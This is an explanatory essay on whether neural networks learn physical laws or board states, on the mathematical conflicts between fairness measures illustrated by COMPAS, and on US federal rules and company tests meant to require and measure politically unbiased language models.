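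A smaller test used three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which had presumably read about Newton's law many times. Each model received the positions in a solar system and ten force values, without being told that they were forces. Each then estimated the remaining values, mostly poorly. The test covered only five solar systems and involved no fine-tuning, so it is much weaker evidence than the main experiment, and companies have since released far more capable models.

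### What a model can learn in place of the law

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that such models learn which moves are legal more reliably than they learn the board position. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict moves in the board game Othello, and at least 99% of the networks' top choices were legal. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the position wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. All five types also tended to treat two different boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both.

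The training target explains this, because distinguishing boards that allow the same moves doesn't help a network that only has to predict the next move, though it would help an agent with long-range goals. But the networks' incomplete picture of the board still held more than a list of legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer could tell which colour had more pieces, one that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 75% for one without that earlier training.

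### Three assumptions that change the result

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had failed and found that much depended on assumptions engineers had built into it.

One problem was how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. The model therefore started training with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space. When they traced a circular orbit through this internal map, the orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Newton's law requires the distance between two bodies, which a model can't calculate without knowing exactly where they are. Using fewer bins, or plain numbers, solved this problem.

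Representing positions as plain numbers caused another problem. Small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so the model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers worked better than bins.

Even then, the model learned something like Kepler's law rather than Newton's. Liu and colleagues tested for this with linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true quantity that the probe accounts for. Which law the model learned depended on how many past positions it could use.

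| Past positions available | R² for Newton's forces | R² for the shape of Kepler's ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Newton's method needs only a planet's last two positions and the force on it to predict the next position. A planet that moves from 10 to 12 along one axis would reach 14 at the next step if nothing pulled on it. If it reaches only 13.9, the force accounts for the missing 0.1. A model given only two positions must find some equivalent of the force to predict well, but a model given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

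The model with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who compared the two models' errors on ordinary orbits would therefore have picked the one without the forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based model would do better in unfamiliar situations. For instance, if a passing star pulled a planet off course, the old ellipse would no longer describe the planet's path, but the law of gravity would still hold.

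Their repair also depends on a simplification. In their simulations, the sun's pull at a given distance was always the same, whereas Vafa's stars differed in mass. A model given only two positions can work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how heavy its star is. It would need more information to predict the orbits in Vafa's data, so the assumption that led to Newton's forces in their simulations could prevent good predictions in Vafa's.

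### What probes can and cannot show

A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a model in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. For example, the internal activity of the model with 100 past positions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the forces. A researcher who had looked only for forces might have concluded that the model had learned a rough version of Newton's law, but the much better fit for ellipses suggests that it had not.

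Vafa's method comes closer to testing what a model uses, because it examines how the model handles new tasks. But it can only compare the model with a world model the researcher specified in advance. A poor result shows that the model doesn't generalise according to that world model, but not how it does generalise. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which answer a different question, so their results don't establish that the repaired model would pass Vafa's test.

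Landau and Keren recommend tracing what the rest of a model does with an internal state. For example, a researcher could change the part of the activity that seems to encode the force and check whether the predicted path bends as Newton's law requires. That would be much stronger evidence than a correlation.

All of these tests require researchers to know what to look for. Researchers could search for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had described them centuries earlier. If a model learned to predict a disease that nobody understands, researchers wouldn't know which quantities to search for inside the model. They could still test whether the model's predictions held under changed conditions, such as a new treatment.

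## Attempts to require and measure unbiased AI

A court that uses risk scores, or a government that wants to buy only unbiased AI, needs a testable definition of "unbiased". Two groups of researchers have proved that almost no program can meet several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. The US government has spent more than a year trying to require political neutrality in its AI contracts.

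### Fairness measures that conflict

Suppose a program flags people who are likely to have some condition. Half of group A have it, and a fifth of group B. The program treats the groups alike in two respects: 80% of the people it flags really have the condition, and it misses 20% of those who do. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers have to be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 500 | 200 |
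| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Don't have the condition | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone without the condition is therefore four times as likely to get a false alarm in group A as in group B. This difference follows from the other figures, not from anyone's choice.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relationship in 2016:

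false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group with the condition, v is the share of flags that are right, and m is the share of true cases that the program misses. If v and m are the same in two groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the program's flags are never wrong, which makes the rate zero in both groups, or it finds no true cases.

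Engineers can equalise the false-positive rates only by giving up something else. To lower group A's rate to 5%, the program could wrongly flag only 25 of its members. If 80% of its flags must still be right, it could correctly flag only 100 members and would miss 80% of the group's true cases. If engineers instead raised group B's rate to 20% without changing the number of missed cases, the program would flag 160 people wrongly and 160 correctly, so only half its flags in that group would be right.

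Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result, also in 2016, for programs that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- the probabilities are calibrated within each group;
- people who have the condition get the same average score in both groups;
- people who don't have it get the same average score in both groups.

The core of the proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the condition and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of true cases, so

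p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If y is 0.8 in both groups of the example, x has to be 0.20 in group A and 0.05 in group B. When p differs, x and y can both match only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the program is never wrong or the groups have the same rate. Coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those exceptions.

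Better prediction reduces the harm. If 95% of flags were right and the program missed only 5% of true cases, the false-positive rates would be 5% for group A and 1.25% for the other group. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than four, but group A's rate would still be four times as high. Johnson notes that the result also applies to human decisions, so a court can't avoid the conflict by having people decide instead of the program.

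### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 of these scores and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled future criminals. But Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* explains that later analysis found defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate whatever their race. Both findings can be true, for the same reason that the program in the example can have equally reliable flags and unequal false alarms.

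Johnson argues that the choice between these standards depends on the harm mistakes cause. People who want equal false-positive rates think it especially harmful to wrongly label a Black defendant dangerous in a justice system that already harms Black people more. Defenders of the program also appeal to harm, since they expect judges to make more biased decisions without it.

The measured rates can be disputed too. ProPublica counted people as reoffending if police arrested them again within two years, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. So in 2019 the statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum proposed adjusting risk predictions until they had the same distribution for Black and white defendants. Johnson doubts that the same adjustment would suit predictions for men and women. Women commit fewer crimes, so equal distributions would probably exaggerate their risk. ProPublica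 found that women were 19.4% more likely than comparable men to get a higher score, so COMPAS may already have exaggerated women's risk.

### The executive order of July 2025

Political bias also needs a standard, and the US government has tried to supply one. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), defines them roughly as follows:

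- *Truth-seeking*: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality*: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

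The government argues that Americans will depend on AI to learn and get information, and that social agendas built into a model can make its output less accurate. Under the order, the government should hesitate to regulate private products but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice truth to ideology. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

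The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The first example is the government's strongest, because records show what the Founding Fathers looked like. Even Smith (2026), a strong critic of the policy, agrees in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that Google's attempt to add diversity to historical images was a bad one. The second example plainly violates symmetry, the standard that Kelly finds behind many cases of bias. In the third, no record could show which answer is right. A test of accuracy could catch only the first, although the order presents all three as threats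 to reliable AI.

The rule for developers is also limited to judgements they build in intentionally. Much of the bias researchers have found in language models came unintentionally from training text or human approval.

### From principles to contracts

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to obtain from each vendor an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. It does not set a pass mark for either principle.

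An agency that wants more information can ask for the standing instructions a vendor gives its model, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results of its tests for bias. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. The memorandum recognises that the importance of each principle depends on the job. For instance, a program that summarises computer break-ins needs truth-seeking more than neutrality. The rules exempt national security systems and expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

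Agencies have since put the principles into contracts in different ways. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff to include both principles in every new request or order for a language model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, held two rounds of public comment on its proposed clause. One draft banned manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" and listed the ways a company might introduce it, including the choice of training data. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, that draft also let the government run unannounced tests and required it to reveal its methods only if it used the results against the contractor.

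The final clause, which becomes mandatory on 19 October 2026, dropped most of this wording. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that puts accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and acknowledges uncertainty. They have seven days to report any material change that makes the model's output substantially more biased or less truthful. If the government ends an order because of a breach, the contractor pays no more than 25% of that order's value toward the cost of removing the model.

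The contractor no longer promises neutrality, but the clause still lets the government assess models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend their use at any time.

The Pentagon kept more of the original language. Its October 2026 contract templates include both principles, and officials may adapt the wording to the risk and complexity of a purchase. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and through the GSA may therefore have to meet two different standards. MeriTalk reports that a contractor who receives written notice of an apparent violation of the Pentagon's terms has 15 business days to respond.

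### Objections to the federal rule

Some critics think the rule is too vague to comply with. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says the GSA's changes reflect that the requirement is technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could apply the label to whatever they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees the same risk but thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did.

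In FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’*, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that objectivity is elusive, that technical efforts to contain perceived bias have not worked, and that foreign customers will reject models shaped by the US government's wishes.

Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the rule has a good aim but weak enforcement. Vendors test their own models and choose how much detail to report. Users' complaints usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. Most of the leading developers already had contracts when the rule came in, and agencies must add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, or before extending them. For example, xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply its Grok model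 for 42 cents per agency.

Hickok's organisation was one of several that complained to the budget office about Grok. They cited its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust-denial talking points. She writes that the government was still expanding its use of the model as of March 2026. If so, the rule had not yet had much effect in a case that involved accuracy as well as neutrality. Her claim that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual goes too far, because they can search for sources and their internal activity partly predicts whether their statements are true.

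Smith argues that the administration's position is itself an ideology, because it assumes that well-designed AI produces neutral truth and treats attempts to correct discrimination as political interference. Her example of the health program that used cost as a proxy for illness fits the order less well than she suggests. The order concerns language models, and correcting the program made it more accurate about who was ill, which is what truth-seeking requires. But the order also lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts it objects to. A vendor could reasonably wonder whether an accurate answer about why Black patients received less care would count as truth or dogma under the order.

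### Tests of political even-handedness

The December memorandum mentions testing models with paired prompts on political topics as one way to measure political bias. For example, a tester asks a model for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, then for one against it. A grader, usually another language model, judges whether the two essays are equally thorough and well argued, and whether the model complied equally readily with both requests.

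Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. By Anthropic's own grading, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. If each pair were marked pass or fail, a score of 95% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so the order of the top four means little. Companies have released newer models since.

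A model can treat both sides equally by refusing both, so Anthropic counted refusals separately. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%. A low overall rate can still hide a slant, since a model that refused 6% of requests from one side and none from the other would also average 3%. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although the two models scored almost the same on even-handedness.

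OpenAI had published a different method a month earlier. It wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scored each answer for five faults: stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, escalating the user's emotion, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, particularly strongly liberal ones. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, and 0.01% of a billion replies is still 100,000.

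Both companies designed the tests for their own models and relied mainly on language models to grade the results. Anthropic checked its results with a GPT-5 grader, which agreed with Anthropic's own grader on 92% of the pairs, while human graders agreed with one another on only 85%. This shows that the graders are consistent, but two models trained on similar text could share the same slant, as they can share other errors.

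In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran a test that was independent of AI companies. More than 10,000 Americans, rather than a machine grader, judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left, and telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant that people saw. The test measures how answers sound to Americans, so an accurate answer may seem slanted if the evidence favours one party's position.

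Paired prompts have the same weakness. Suppose one prompt asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism, and the other asks for an essay arguing that they don't. A model that writes both with equal confidence is even-handed, but the first essay is false. Testers can keep only questions on which reasonable people disagree, but deciding which questions those are can be political too.

An average can also hide slant on individual topics. Suppose a tester scores slant from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that scores −0.4 on half the topics and +0.4 on the rest averages zero, the same as a model that shows no slant on any topic. An agency that wanted help with only one of those topics would need the score for that topic.

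### Approximating neutrality

A 2025 paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which FedScoop quotes, calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". Any answer has to include some facts and leave out others, and even its wording can favor one side. For example, a model that explains American inheritance taxes may call them an "estate tax" or a "death tax", and each term has its supporters.

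Jillian Fisher and her colleagues, who made this case, argue that developers can still approximate neutrality. A model can decline to answer, describe several reasonable views, or say that its answer takes a side. Companies can also offer models with different leanings and let users choose. The right approach depends on the request. Declining makes sense when someone asks whom to vote for but is unhelpful when they ask how to register. Describing several views suits a question about abortion better than one about who won an election.

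The executive order is closer to this approach than its title suggests. It lets vendors disclose their standing instructions and test results, and it permits partisan judgements the user can readily see. Disclosure lets a buyer take a slant into account but doesn't remove it, and it works only for slants the developer knows about.

### Whether algorithms can be free of values

Johnson denies that any useful algorithm could be completely neutral. She asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no prejudice and no interest in profit could build a useful algorithm without relying on social or ethical values. Defenders of value-free science accept that a learner needs assumptions beyond its data, but they would allow only standards meant to lead to truth, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Johnson gives two arguments against this view.

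One argument starts from the consequences of mistakes. A program that detects people may be good enough to switch on office lights if it is right 75% of the time, but a self-driving car needs one that is nearly perfect. Facts about a program's accuracy can't determine how much accuracy is enough. A defender of value-free AI can reply that a program should only state probabilities and leave decisions to people, which is how the makers of COMPAS describe its use. Johnson grants that this might keep a small area free of values. But most programs in use sort, rank or classify, and risk scores influence judges even when they are meant only as advice.

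Johnson also argues, following the philosopher Helen Longino, that standards such as simplicity can bring in social values unnoticed. In 1992, American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average differences in how the two sexes process the drug. Two decades later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Treating all patients alike was simpler, and Johnson argues that it seemed natural because researchers took men as the standard case. This example supports only part of her conclusion, since a researcher who cared only about accuracy would also have had a reason to check whether women reacted differently.

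Sterkenburg agrees that values are unavoidable in practice but thinks Johnson's arguments reach their conclusion too quickly. He argues that if nothing can ultimately justify the assumptions behind induction, social values can't either, so the lack of a justification doesn't show that induction must rely on them. He separates general rules for learning from assumptions about a particular subject, and finds that engineers can often justify both on grounds of truth alone.

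His example is a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. They designed its network around the belief, which could be wrong, that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere. They chose squared error over a simple count of wrong answers for a technical reason. The network learned by making many small adjustments, which requires a measure of error that changes smoothly. They also had to judge whether digits from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, were representative enough of other people's handwriting.

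Sterkenburg treats fairness measures as part of deciding what problem a program should solve, not as assumptions it needs in order to learn. He admits that the distinction blurs in practice, because engineers can build a fairness measure into the training target. He also mostly sets aside the argument from the consequences of mistakes, which many philosophers consider the strongest. So his account limits Johnson's conclusion without overturning it. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* treats the value-free ideal as "dead and buried" and discusses how to distinguish legitimate values from illegitimate ones.

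Sterkenburg's distinction is useful to anyone writing a test, because evidence can settle only some of the choices. In the example of the two groups, researchers can check whether 50% of one group and 20% of the other have the condition. They can't check this way whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case, because that depends on what happens to people after the program flags them and on how much those harms matter.
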